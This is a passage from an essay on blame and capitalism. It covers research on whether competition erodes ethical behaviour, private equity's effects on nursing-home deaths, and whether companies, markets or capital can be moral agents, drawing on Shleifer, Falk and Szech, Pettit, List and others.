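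The test's result also depends on how many owners we replace. One decent owner cannot install the extraction system, but if every workshop had a decent owner, all of them could install it and charge 108. Someone who blames "the owners" for the dust may therefore be right about the group, whose combined motives produce it, but wrong about each member, who could not have cleared it just by being a better person. The arrangement would be fragile, since an unscrupulous newcomer could charge 100 and take the trade. The potters' petition was a way to get the same result without relying on every owner's conscience.

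*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) explains unethical conduct by both owners' motives and competition. It assumes that owners value behaving ethically and, as with any normal good, will spend more on it as they get richer. If one firm hires children because they are cheaper, it can lower its prices. Its rivals then earn less, so they are willing to spend less on avoiding child labor. In the extreme case, they must hire children or close. Otherwise, they can still afford not to hire children but are less willing to, which excuses them less than if the alternative were closing.

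Shleifer applies the argument to bribery, executive pay, misleading accounts and the commercial ventures of universities, as well as to child labour. Bribery is the most instructive case, because he separates bribes that cut a firm's costs from bribes that raise them. An importer who pays an official to overlook part of a tariff can undercut honest importers, so competition spreads the practice. A builder who has to pay for a permit he was entitled to anyway is worse off, and has every reason to complain to the police. Greed is present in both cases, but only one of them gives an advantage over rivals. (Extortion over permits is common all the same. Shleifer's explanation is that in some countries senior officials sell government posts to whoever can collect the most bribes.)

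Shleifer makes a similar point about executive pay. During the technology bubble around 2000, critics blamed enormous pay packages on chief executives' greed. He thinks it equally plausible that shareholders were happy to pay for someone who could talk up the share price, since they could sell before it fell. This explanation still involves greed, but attributes some of it to the shareholders.

His paper offers arguments and examples but no statistical test. Still, its prediction fits the workshop. Moral pressure should work best on firms with rents, which are earnings above what they need to stay in business. Protesters can shame Nike out of using child labour because its brand name brings in money to spare, but an unknown subcontractor competing on the price of shoes can't afford to stop using it. Shleifer says he means neither to excuse nor to condemn the practices he describes. He is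 hopeful about the long run because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical behaviour.

### Experiments with mice, money and medals

Competition might also change the owners, by making people more willing to do harm they could easily avoid. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered some participants €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and a laboratory would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and kept those that participants saved. Of the 124 people who made this choice alone and only once, 46% took the money.

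Other participants bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20. If they agreed, they got the money and the mouse died. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72%) were willing to accept €10 or less. A third group traded in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, and the figure there was 76%, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The researchers concluded that markets lower moral values.

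In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggests that traders in a large market can tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will." This could be true in the larger market, which had nine sellers and only seven buyers. A seller who refused might save no mouse, because the other eight could still supply every buyer. In the market with one seller and one buyer, a refusal always saved the mouse, yet nearly as many sellers agreed to the trade. So the excuse can't explain most of the gap between people who traded and people who chose alone.

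Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, soon called Falk and Szech's conclusion unfounded and argued that the data supported the opposite one. The most informative reply was *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir 2020), which pointed out that the people who chose alone had decided once, whereas the pairs had traded ten times, and that Falk and Szech had counted a seller as willing if he accepted a low price in any of the ten rounds. The repetition might therefore have caused the difference.

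To find out, they varied the market and the number of rounds separately. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The experimenters would make the donation only if the participant turned down money for himself. The table shows the share of participants who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
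|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Trading in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing only the top left and bottom right figures, as Falk and Szech in effect did, gives a gap like theirs. But the market made almost no difference to people who decided once, and the difference over ten rounds was small enough to be chance. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price over the ten rounds instead of the lowest, both groups were at about 57%.

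Among those who decided alone ten times, about 40% named the same price in every round, and they were no greedier than people who had decided once. The rest changed their price between rounds, perhaps because doing the right thing in one round made them feel free to take the money in another. This is only mildly reassuring about business, because owners face the same choice week after week. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, owners may sometimes take the money for the same reason, but so may a hospital administrator or a civil servant with no competitors.

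*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an earlier paper by Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, reports an experiment in which firms could offer either a cheap product that harmed a third party or a harmless one that cost more to make. About 45% of the products traded were harmless, whereas the harmful product would have taken the whole market if everyone had cared only about money. Customers who are willing to pay more to avoid harm reduce the competitive pressure on firms to cause it. This market had a good many such customers, but about 55% of sales still did harm.

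Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Competition and moral behavior*. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran all the designs on a total of 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus for claiming more than someone else. In another, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, the winners got only symbolic medals before deciding whether to add to or reduce other players' money.

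On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, less than half the size researchers conventionally call small. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than one who had not about 52 times in 100. Results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Four designs found clear evidence of harm from competition and one found clear evidence of benefit. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could plausibly show anything from a moderate harm to a fairly small benefit, which is a reason not to rely much on the experiments with mice or leprosy patients alone. They also warn that online contests between strangers may not represent competition elsewhere.

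These results are evidence against the idea that competition quickly makes decent people much greedier. They have little bearing on Marx's argument, because nobody in the experiments faced ruin, and a participant who refused the money gave up at most about €20. The potters complained that they employed children even though their values were intact.

### When the owner changes and the market does not

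A proper test of the system account would replace the owners of businesses while leaving their markets unchanged. Something close to this has happened in the United States, where private equity firms have bought many nursing homes. These firms raise money from investors, buy businesses, usually with a lot of debt, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In 2019, members of Congress Sherrod Brown, Elizabeth Warren and Mark Pocan wrote to several of these firms to ask how far their emphasis on profits and short-term returns was responsible for declining care.

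Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study compared each acquired home before and after its purchase, which removes lasting differences between homes, and adjusted for yearly changes in each local market. The remaining difference is roughly the effect of the new owner.

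Their main measure was whether a short-stay patient died during the stay or in the following 90 days. In a simple comparison, the increase was 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average death rate. But the new owners had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used people's tendency to choose a nearby home. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill someone is, so differences in distance can stand in for randomly assigning patients to homes. With this method, the increase was 11%.

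The homes had cut hours per patient by 3% for nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care. They employed more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and some patients did slightly better under the new owners. The increase in deaths was mainly among lower-risk patients.

This is good evidence against the claim that the market left no choice. The previous owners had faced the same wages, rivals and government payment rates, and fewer of their patients had died. They too were in business for profit, so the study compares ordinary profit-seeking with a more intense kind. It is weaker evidence about personal greed. A fund manager who accepted lower returns to keep more assistants might soon lose his investors, and nobody has tested whether replacing a hard fund manager with a kind one changes the results. The incentives of this form of ownership may matter more than the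 character of its managers. If so, some of the blame belongs to those who chose the form.

The homes' accounts also show that a thin profit margin can be misleading. Nursing homes often report margins of only 1% or 2%, which suggests almost no slack, and Gupta and colleagues found no change in net income after a purchase. But the homes paid more in fees to their new owners and more in rent, which can rise when an owner sells the buildings to raise cash. Their interest payments more than tripled. Suppose the workshop's owner borrows against the business, pockets the loan and leaves the business paying an extra 4 a year in interest. Its profit falls from 5 to 1, and the manager can truthfully say that it can't afford guards costing 3. The manager is under real pressure, but it comes from the owner's borrowing rather than from competition, so the owner cannot use it as an excuse.

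The researchers acknowledge that private equity firms chose which homes to buy, so the results may not hold for the average home. They also think the same owners would behave better if the government paid for good outcomes. Quality fell most in homes that drew a larger share of their income from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. A strong profit motive does more damage where the rules reward the wrong things, so this case still gives some support to blaming the system.

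Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta in which private equity owners of nursing homes increased the availability of nurses where the homes had many local competitors and reduced it where they had few. Competition drove standards down in Marx's mills, but nursing homes may have less to gain from undercutting rivals on price and more from attracting patients with better staffing, because government programmes provide about three-quarters of their revenue. That explanation is uncertain, since patients seem to respond weakly to published quality ratings. But if the finding is right, these owners did most harm where they faced the least competition, as one would expect if their motives, rather than competitive pressure, were the cause.

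Other research on nursing homes has mostly found harm too. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes bought by private equity firms with 9,562 other for-profit homes and found that long-stay residents in the private equity homes had more emergency visits and avoidable hospital admissions. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and linked private equity ownership to higher mortality and more breaches of care standards, although some aspects of care had improved.

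Private equity's record in hospitals is different. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, which covers more than 21 million Medicare patients, found that the 30-day death rate for heart attack patients was 1.4 percentage points lower at hospitals that private equity firms had bought. It found no significant difference for the other four conditions. Private equity firms thus seem to do harm in one business and perhaps some good in another, though their appetite for profit is presumably the same in both.

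### Owners who help to make the rules

Critics of the system account, which treats competition as something that happens to owners, object that owners also help to make the rules they compete under. Marx's own history of the English factory laws supports this objection. The Factory Act of 1833 was to limit children under 13 to eight hours' work a day, in stages. Manufacturers campaigned against it so fiercely that in 1835 the government proposed lowering the age limit to 12, though the House of Commons refused. Once the Act was in force, employers moved children between shifts in such complicated relays that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. According to Marx, Parliament also had to bar mill owners, and their fathers, sons and brothers, from sitting as magistrates in factory cases.

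Competition is a much weaker excuse for fighting the law than for long hours. A mill owner who shortens the working day alone may lose customers to his competitors, but if Parliament shortens it for everyone, they have to bear the cost too. He may still worry about mills abroad, or about having older machinery than his neighbours, but he can't say that his neighbours forced him to fight the law. Not all owners fought it. The Staffordshire potters asked for a law of their own, and some manufacturers who obeyed the 1833 Act petitioned Parliament to complain about rivals who broke it.

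The same is true of the dust in the workshop. No owner can afford to install the extraction system alone, but a law could require it of everyone, and if customers then paid 108, each owner would be back to a profit of 5. An owner therefore risks little by supporting such a law. If he instead spends 1 a year lobbying against it, he is using his slack to keep the dust in the air, and he is to blame for that even though he could not have afforded to clear it alone. This argument applies more to large firms and trade associations than to small employers whom ministers never consult.

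Shleifer doubts that regulation can do much against competition where the state is weak. For about ten years, factory inspectors complained that they could not enforce the 1833 Act, but later laws closed many of its gaps. Even Marx, a critic of Parliament, reported that the health of workers under the factory laws had greatly improved, although death rates among their children remained terrible.

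### Whether blaming capitalism lets people off

Another objection is that blaming "capitalism" or "the system" lets individuals avoid blame. This is partly right, because owners have an interest in believing that they had no choice, as do AI companies that point to their rivals. People can say that someone else would have done the same thing even if they never considered acting differently.

But on the system account, properly stated, competitive pressure excuses an owner only for harms it left him unable to afford to prevent. If a workshop owner cannot pay 8 for clean air, that doesn't excuse him when someone loses a hand in an unguarded press. The pressure must also have been his reason for not preventing the harm. Suppose he refused the extraction system without asking what it cost, because he didn't care about his workers' lungs. Competition explains why even an owner who cared would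 have failed to clear the air, but his workers can still resent him for not trying, since competition wasn't the reason he didn't.

Even an owner who can't afford to treat workers better can usually leave the trade. Leaving would often do little for the workers, since a buyer may run the business the same way, but having that option weakens the owner's excuse. Steinbeck's tractor driver earns three dollars a day and has children to feed, while someone who can sell a factory and live on the proceeds is choosing between a business that harms people and a smaller fortune. Weber's word "ruin" covers both, but the threat of ruin excuses the driver much more than the owner.

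## Whether a company can be blamed as well as its members

Steinbeck's tenants say a bank is only made of men, and the owners' spokesmen say it is something more. American law takes the spokesmen's view, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court concluded that a company, like a person, can be criminally responsible for what it does. But according to *Corporations Under Criminal Law* (2022), sceptics still object, as they have for centuries, that a company has no mind apart from those of the people in it and so cannot have the guilty state of mind that the law requires. If they are right, a court may still make a company pay, but any fault lies with its members or with nobody.

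Philosophers who reject this objection hold that a company can be a group agent, meaning an organised group that forms judgments and acts on them as a unit. If so, something other than a human being may deserve blame.

### Decisions that belong to the company

The American philosopher Peter French gave an influential early defence of this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He had to show that a company can act for reasons of its own, and he looked for them in what he called its internal decision structure. The structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's.

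Suppose three executives of an oil company have the authority to decide whether it will join a cartel. They read their subordinates' reports and vote to join because it would raise profits, which is their aim under company policy. On French's account, the company has intentionally joined the cartel for profit. One executive may have voted for it in the hope of promotion, and another may dislike cartels, but neither fact changes the company's reason. If the same three privately agreed to rob a jeweller, no rule would make the robbery an act of the company.

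French first concluded that companies count as moral persons, but *Zombies Incorporated*, a more recent paper on corporate agency, notes that he eventually gave up that version of his view. An organisation chart also shows how a company is supposed to make decisions, which may not be how it makes them. And a sceptic can say that the company's reason is just the one its executives have agreed to act on, so there is nothing here beyond the executives.

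Philip Pettit gives an example that is harder to explain away. Three employees who run a firm together must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a device that would protect them from electric shocks. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
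| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, yet all three employees reject the conclusion. None of them has reasoned badly. But if the firm adopts the majority view in every column, it contradicts itself, because it accepts all three conditions for buying the device and then refuses to buy it. It could instead vote only on the purchase and refuse it, but then no reason it gave for refusing would have majority support. Or it could vote only on the premises and do what follows from them, which would mean buying the device even though none of the employees thinks it should.

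Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma, and it can arise in other groups too. List (2019) explains in *Group Responsibility* that a democratically run group that wants consistent judgments on several connected questions can't always follow its majority on each of them. A real company usually faces such questions months apart. If it told its insurer in January that the wiring was dangerous and its suppliers in March that the device worked, it can't easily claim in June that it has no reason to buy the device. For others to be able to deal with it, the company has to treat its earlier judgments as commitments, even when its members would now prefer to forget them.

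List and Pettit take this to show that a group can have a modest kind of mind. The firm's views depend entirely on what its members think and do, but nobody could work out its view of the purchase by asking the members what they think of the purchase. One would have to know what the firm has already accepted and how it reasons. List adds that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. He thinks this is a provisional reason to believe that firms and states have beliefs and goals, much as physicists believe in the forces that their explanations need. The strength of this argument depends on whether such explanations are indispensable or only convenient.

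The example also relies on the employees voting honestly. Employee A, who thinks the device is useless, could block the purchase by voting that the danger is not serious. If members can foresee the result of their votes, the group may end up with the view they already wanted.

But a company's view can differ from its members' views even without a voting paradox. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) imagine Acme, a chemical manufacturer committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. Its directors may all care about rivers, but their job is to reason from Acme's priorities, so they may vote to weaken its environmental policy when it becomes too expensive. They may also never hear of a cleaner method because their subordinates dropped it before the proposals reached the board. Such cases are familiar in large organisations and are probably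 better evidence for group agents than the example of the three employees.

### Whether a company meets the conditions for blame

An agent is fit for blame only if it faces a moral choice, can judge the options, and can act on its judgment. Volkswagen seems to have met all three conditions when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and made the cars look cleaner than they were. It had to choose between deceiving regulators and obeying the law. Its engineers and lawyers could tell it what effects the fumes had and what the law required, and nobody forced it to cheat.

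The condition on control is the hardest for a company to meet, because a company acts only through people. List answers that an agent controls an action if its own intention makes the difference to whether the action happens. Steinbeck's tractor driver warns the tenant that if the tenant shot him, another man would soon be on the tractor. The bank could presumably replace the driver just as easily if he refused to drive. This partly excuses him, but it is also evidence that the bank is in control, since a change in the bank's policy would save the house and a change of driver would not.

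A company can make moral judgments only if people have given it some way of making them, such as a safety committee that can stop production or a board that has to consider the harm its plans might do. A company whose founders set up no such procedures might therefore be exempt from blame, as a dog is. List suggests that the state should refuse to license powerful organisations in high-stakes businesses unless they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. Pettit has also argued for blaming companies that are not yet fully fit to be blamed, as parents reproach a small child, because this may lead their members to create the missing procedures. Until they do, the people who set up the company without them are a better target for blame.

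### When no member has done enough

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. Yet, as List recounts, the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. He calls such a shortfall a responsibility void and argues that blaming the company can fill it.

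Some individuals were clearly at fault in the ferry case, since the ship sailed with its bow doors open while the sailor who should have closed them was asleep. A cleaner case is a chemical works where an engineer installs a valve that is safe as long as someone inspects it every month. A maintenance planner, seeing no faults in five years of records, moves the inspections to every three months, as industry guidelines allow. A production manager then raises the pressure slightly, keeping it below the limit printed on the valve. Each acts reasonably given what they know, but together their decisions cause the valve to burst and poison people living nearby.

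If one person had known all three facts and never thought to compare them, we would call them negligent. The company had all three in its files. It could have told someone to compare them, and it had good reason to because it handled poison. This is the argument for saying that the company was at fault even if no employee was.

An individualist, who thinks that only human beings can be responsible, will say that what happened at the chemical works was just an accident. List agrees that some collective harms are accidents. If an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians causes a stampede in a town centre, people may get hurt even though neither the crowd nor the police did anything wrong. He also warns against inferring that companies can be responsible from the fact that we would otherwise have nobody to blame. The chemical works differs from the crowd because it was organised, had the information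 and could have acted on it.

But the directors are at fault too if they neglected to set up any system for comparing such decisions. If they did everything anyone could reasonably expect, it is hard to say what more the company should have done. So it may be rare for a company to be wholly to blame while all its members are innocent. It is probably much more common for several people to be slightly careless and for the company's failure to be far worse than any of theirs.

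Some apparent responsibility voids, where no member seems responsible for what the group did, are not real. Suppose nine directors vote seven to two to dump waste in a river. Each of the seven can say that the motion would have passed without his vote. But List discusses a test under which someone contributes to an outcome if his act is a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Five votes were enough to pass the motion, and each of the seven votes belongs to a set of five that would have fallen short without it. All seven directors therefore share responsibility for the dumping.

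That test gives a less clear answer when nobody voted for the outcome. List describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant did something, whether his contract forbade it, and whether the contract was valid. The defendant is liable only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Each judge answers no to a different question, so each thinks the defendant is not liable, but a court that follows the majority on each question will find him liable. If the contract was in fact invalid, the court's verdict is wrong even though every judge's own verdict is right. The judges might still be to blame for following the procedure when they could all see that it led to a verdict they rejected.

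### Whose act it is

In a 1983 paper, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez denied that companies could be responsible for anything. He argued that people are morally responsible only for acts that originate in them, meaning acts they intended and carried out by moving their own bodies. A company has no body, so some person must do whatever the company is said to do, and that person has a mind of his own and could have refused.

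Velasquez can explain why people are responsible for some of what they do through others. On his view, a general who orders a massacre is responsible for it, although his soldiers do the shooting, because he moves his own lips to give the order. List has a better objection. He imagines someone whose cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, has been replaced by a system that is itself an agent. When she raises her arm, it is still she who raises it, so an agent can have other agents among its working parts. Velasquez is right that employees remain answerable for their own part, since they can understand what they are doing and refuse to do it, but their responsibility does not rule out the company's.

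Alan Strudler's *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (2023) grants for the sake of argument that groups can be agents and asks who belongs to the group agent accused of wrongdoing. He imagines three pirates who seize a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to turn south, and one turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates may form a group agent, but the crew had no part in the decision and is not part of the agent that made it. Strudler thinks a large company is similar. Most Volkswagen employees were fitting windscreens, cleaning floors or serving lunch, and knew nothing about the software used to cheat emissions tests.

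This leaves defenders of corporate blame with a dilemma. If the agent is only the management, Strudler argues, then anyone who has blamed the management adds nothing by blaming Volkswagen. If the agent includes the whole workforce, something has to connect the workforce to the fraud. Pettit suggests that employees commit themselves to backing what the company's spokesmen say. Strudler replies that an electrician agrees to take orders about wiring in return for wages, and has neither the authority nor any reason to endorse the company's choice of tyres, let alone a crime. He concludes that prosecutors should stop charging companies.

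Strudler is right about the electrician, but a company may not need that kind of commitment. On Björnsson and Hess's account, it needs only employees who reliably carry out its plans, whatever their reasons. A defender of corporate blame can also deny that every part of an agent must have had something to do with its wrongdoing. A liar's liver is part of her but has nothing to do with her lie. Blaming Volkswagen would then imply nothing about the people who fit its windscreens.

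Even if Strudler wins this argument, the agent at fault would still not be a human being on the view he grants for argument's sake. A board or a management team is smaller than the company, but it is also a group, and on that view it can hold positions that none of its members holds.

### A company that feels nothing

Another objection is that a company cannot feel guilty. If moral agents must be capable of guilt and indignation, as some hold, companies seem not to qualify. In reply, Björnsson and Hess describe guilt by its effects. It keeps a person's attention on the wrong, moves her to make amends for reasons other than fear of punishment, and disposes her to accept criticism and change her ways. They argue that if a company can have something that works like beliefs and desires, it can also have something that works like guilt.

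In their example, a competitor reveals that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. After an investigation, the board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, pays to repair the river and changes its methods. It may do so because its policy is to put right the harm it causes, even at a cost, rather than because it has calculated that an apology would help sales. Its employees may gradually become more careful without being told to.

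LeBar (2019) points out that this kind of argument has to show that the company itself, rather than its members, has the capacities that moral agency requires. Björnsson and Hess try to do this by supposing that every member of Acme might privately think the accusation false while still carrying out the company's policy of repentance. This separates the company's response from its members' feelings, but it also makes the response look less like guilt, because we would normally call an apology insincere if nobody involved in making it believed there was anything to apologise for. Björnsson and Hess accept that a company's guilt would normally be deeper if its members shared it.

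Many people also want a wrongdoer to suffer from knowing what he has done. Björnsson and Hess deny that this is essential, and add that a company in Acme's position would face internal conflict, which it has a motive to avoid. This conflict is an adequate substitute for the pain of guilt if that pain matters only because it makes people attend to their guilt, but if the suffering matters in itself, reorganising the company is a poor replacement for it.

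The disagreement is therefore partly about what blame is. A company that can understand a charge, answer it and reform seems a suitable target if blame is a judgment of fault or a protest, but may not be if blame is a kind of anger that seeks remorse. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) describes this as a paradox, because companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities for being angrily blamed. He thinks recognising more than one kind of responsibility can resolve it.

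*Zombies Incorporated* argues that companies lack a psychology like ours, because anything with such a psychology is owed an important kind of moral concern and companies are not owed it. On this view, companies are zombies that only imitate agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The paper still finds practical reasons to go on treating companies as responsible, partly as a bluff that may make them behave better. In a study of French's theory, Axeman raises the similar possibility that people pass moral judgment on companies to get them to accept responsibility for compensation.

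List could accept most of this. He agrees that companies have no experiences and therefore no rights except those useful to human beings. Dissolving a company can wrong people but not the company itself. He thinks, however, that an agent can have duties without mattering for its own sake, because having duties depends on being able to judge and act. The zombie argument refutes the view that a company is the same kind of agent as a person. It doesn't show that only that kind of agent can be at fault, which is what the two sides disagree about.

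### Managers who shelter behind the company

Velasquez also worried that people who have blamed a company will not look for individuals to blame. According to Garrett (1989), the idea that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be passed down to individuals is attractive to both critics and defenders of business. Critics would get a legitimate target for their outrage, while defenders could insist that the managers were innocent.

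But blaming the company does not mean blaming its managers less. List holds that individuals can be responsible for carrying out a company's decisions, for authorising them as directors or shareholders, or for designing the organisation that made them. We can judge a manager as we would an owner, by asking whether a decent person in the same position would have acted differently. After the emissions fraud, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States, and American courts also sent two of its employees to prison.

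There is still a practical danger that a prosecutor will find it easier to accept a large fine from a company than to prove what an executive knew. The fine will fall largely on shareholders, some of whom bought their shares after the wrongdoing. This is a good reason not to let companies settle on their managers' behalf, but it doesn't show that companies are never at fault.

It is less obvious what the company's fault adds once we have blamed its officers and condemned its rules. In the chemical works, we might find that a director was a little careless and that the inspection rule was a bad one. The director's carelessness does not amount to the poisoning of a street, and a bad rule is not guilty of anything and cannot explain itself or make amends. The company can explain what went wrong and make amends, since it adopted and kept the rule, has the records, and can write a better rule.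 It can also still exist after everyone involved has retired. In 2015 Mitsubishi apologised to a former American prisoner of war for the forced labour he had done for it during the Second World War. The executives who made the apology could not have confessed to the wrong as their own, since they had not done it.

A legal duty to pay would have secured compensation without proof of fault, but victims often want an admission of fault as well as money, and only a party that was at fault can honestly make one. Blaming the company adds less when a few executives knew what they were doing and hid it from everyone else. The company's fault may then be hard to distinguish from theirs, and the main reason to pursue the company is that it can afford to pay.

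## Whether capital as a whole passes the test for agency

A company consists of people, outlasts them and can reach decisions that none of them favours. The economy around it seems to do much the same on a larger scale, so anyone who accepts that a company can be an agent has to say why capital is not one too. Marx and Land both wrote of it in such terms, and newspapers still report that the markets have punished a government or lost patience with it. James Carville, an adviser to President Bill Clinton, joked in 1993 that he would like to be reincarnated as the bond market, because it could intimidate everybody. (Governments and companies borrow in this market by selling bonds, which are promises to repay, and investors then trade the bonds with one another.)

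Markets and capital need separate tests for agency, because capital might pass even if markets fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) defines markets as institutions in which people or organisations exchange goods and services, and notes that they could in principle exist in a society that organised the ownership of capital differently. Capital as a whole also includes the firms that do the trading, and inside them managers mostly give orders rather than negotiate prices.

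### Robots, rescuers and bond traders

In *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* (2014), Philip Pettit argues that even a simple robot that collects cans can be an agent, provided that its goals and representations hold up across varied circumstances. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) gives a similar example of a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table. It scans the table, registers which objects are on their sides, and adjusts its grip and route to the size, shape and distance of each one. In bad light it may misjudge where a bottle is, and it may knock one off the edge. These count as failures because the robot has a goal and some way of registering what is on the table. Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it keeps turning towards the sun, because it only has to adjust to the sun's angle.

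Groups can fail the test even when they achieve something together. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share an aim and carry it out well. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if they had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful people might think of. A company, by contrast, has a purpose that carries over from one situation to the next, and procedures for working out how to pursue it, which remain when the staff change.

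Pettit concludes that the bond market is only a network of traders, and an invented case shows why this is plausible. A government owes 100 to each of ten funds that hold its bonds. If all ten keep lending, it can repay the full 1,000. Then a rumour of default spreads. A fund that sells at once can get 90, and one that waits may get 60, so all ten try to sell. The government can no longer borrow, and the bonds end up worth 600 in total. A single investor who held all the bonds would have lent again and collected the 1,000.

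None of the funds has made a mistake, given what it expected the others to do. If the market as a whole had the goal of preserving its money, it failed badly, but nothing in the market could have foreseen this and held the sellers back. Agents can also defeat their own ends, as smokers do, but a smoker can notice the harm he is doing to himself and try to stop. In the bond market, only the ten funds can notice anything, and each does so separately.

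### Prices, obstacles and beehives

The best case for capital's agency begins with prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the argument famous in 1945, gave the example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. *The epistemic division of labour in markets* (Herzog 2020) quotes Hayek's comparison of the price system to "a system of telecommunications", in which producers watch a few pointers as an engineer watches dials. A price therefore has much of what a representation needs. It changes as the world changes, it guides what people do, and it can be wrong, as when a false rumour about a mine sends it up.

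But a representation can guide people without belonging to a larger agent that they make up. Everyone in a village may dress according to the thermometer in the square, but that does not mean the village decides what to wear. The price of tin guides both a cannery that wants cheap cans and a speculator who wants the price to rise. The price would count as the market's own representation only if it served some goal of the market's, so the argument from prices cannot establish agency by itself.

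The help might come from the way markets get round obstacles. If a city caps rents, flats become scarce, landlords let repairs slide, and tenants offer "key money" on the side. If a state bans trade with its neighbour, the goods travel through a third country. When a currency collapses, people trade in foreign notes or cigarettes. All this is a good deal more varied than what a sunflower does. A defender of market agency can add that we don't ask a wolf to state its goals before we call it an agent. We watch what it does, and we could apply the same kind of observable test to a market:

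- whether it persists while its surroundings change
- whether its past affects its later behaviour
- whether different interventions produce different, structured responses
- whether it recovers after a disruption

Markets do well on all of these. Their past survives in stocks, contracts and debts, and they have come back after wars and revolutions.

But a river does well on this test too. It persists through the seasons, and its bed keeps traces of earlier floods. A weir and an embankment affect it in different ways, and if a landslide blocks its channel, it may cut another. After a drought it returns. Something that lacked these signs would be a poor candidate for agency, but they do not separate agents from other things that are hard to stop. We can also explain each response to the rent cap by what the people involved want. The landlord wants more money and the tenant wants a flat, and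 neither needs to care whether the market survives.

Pettit accepts that colonies of ants and bees act for goals as a single animal does, though each insect is itself an agent and none directs the rest. This makes market agency harder to dismiss, because the lack of a central director cannot be what disqualifies a market. Pettit answers that insects play their parts more or less mechanically, whereas humans can form a group agent only by knowingly going along with what it requires of them. He says we can in principle be asked to justify or excuse anything we do for a group.

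This shows that traders remain answerable for their trades. It is less clear that it rules out a market agent, since an agent can have other agents among its parts. A better reason to separate the two cases is that the bees in a colony share a fate. Scouts inspect several sites for a new nest, but the swarm settles in one, and if the site is bad, the whole colony may die. In a market, one trader's loss is often another's gain, and some people get rich from a crash.

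### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more generous way to decide what counts as an agent. Someone playing against a chess computer usually predicts its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, not by thinking about its circuits. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. In his view, if this strategy works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, there is no further question about whether the thing really has beliefs.

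The intentional stance is useful only where it gives us predictions we could not get as easily without it. Without this condition, the strategy would work for everything. Dennett's own example is a lectern, whose behaviour we could predict perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay exactly where it is. He answers that we gain nothing by this, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

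Taking the intentional stance towards capital does help us make some predictions. An economist who has never met a depositor can predict that a heavy new tax on bank deposits will send money abroad, and "capital flees from taxes" is a handy way to remember why. She could hardly trace every transfer, but she could reach the same prediction by taking the intentional stance towards the depositors and supposing that most of them would rather not pay. Taking the stance towards individuals also works in cases where taking it towards capital as a whole fails. When a newspaper reports that the market expects a company to do well, every share bought has also been sold, and many of the sellers may expect the opposite. To predict how much trading there will be, one has to know how far people disagree, and treating the market as a single mind with one opinion leaves out that disagreement.

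So by Dennett's own standard, the case for agency is stronger for people and firms than for capital. Dennett did extend the standard to very simple systems, and was willing to credit a thermostat with a few beliefs about the temperature of a room. If capital is an agent only in that sense, we can accept that it is one without finding anything in it to resent.

### Comparison with natural selection

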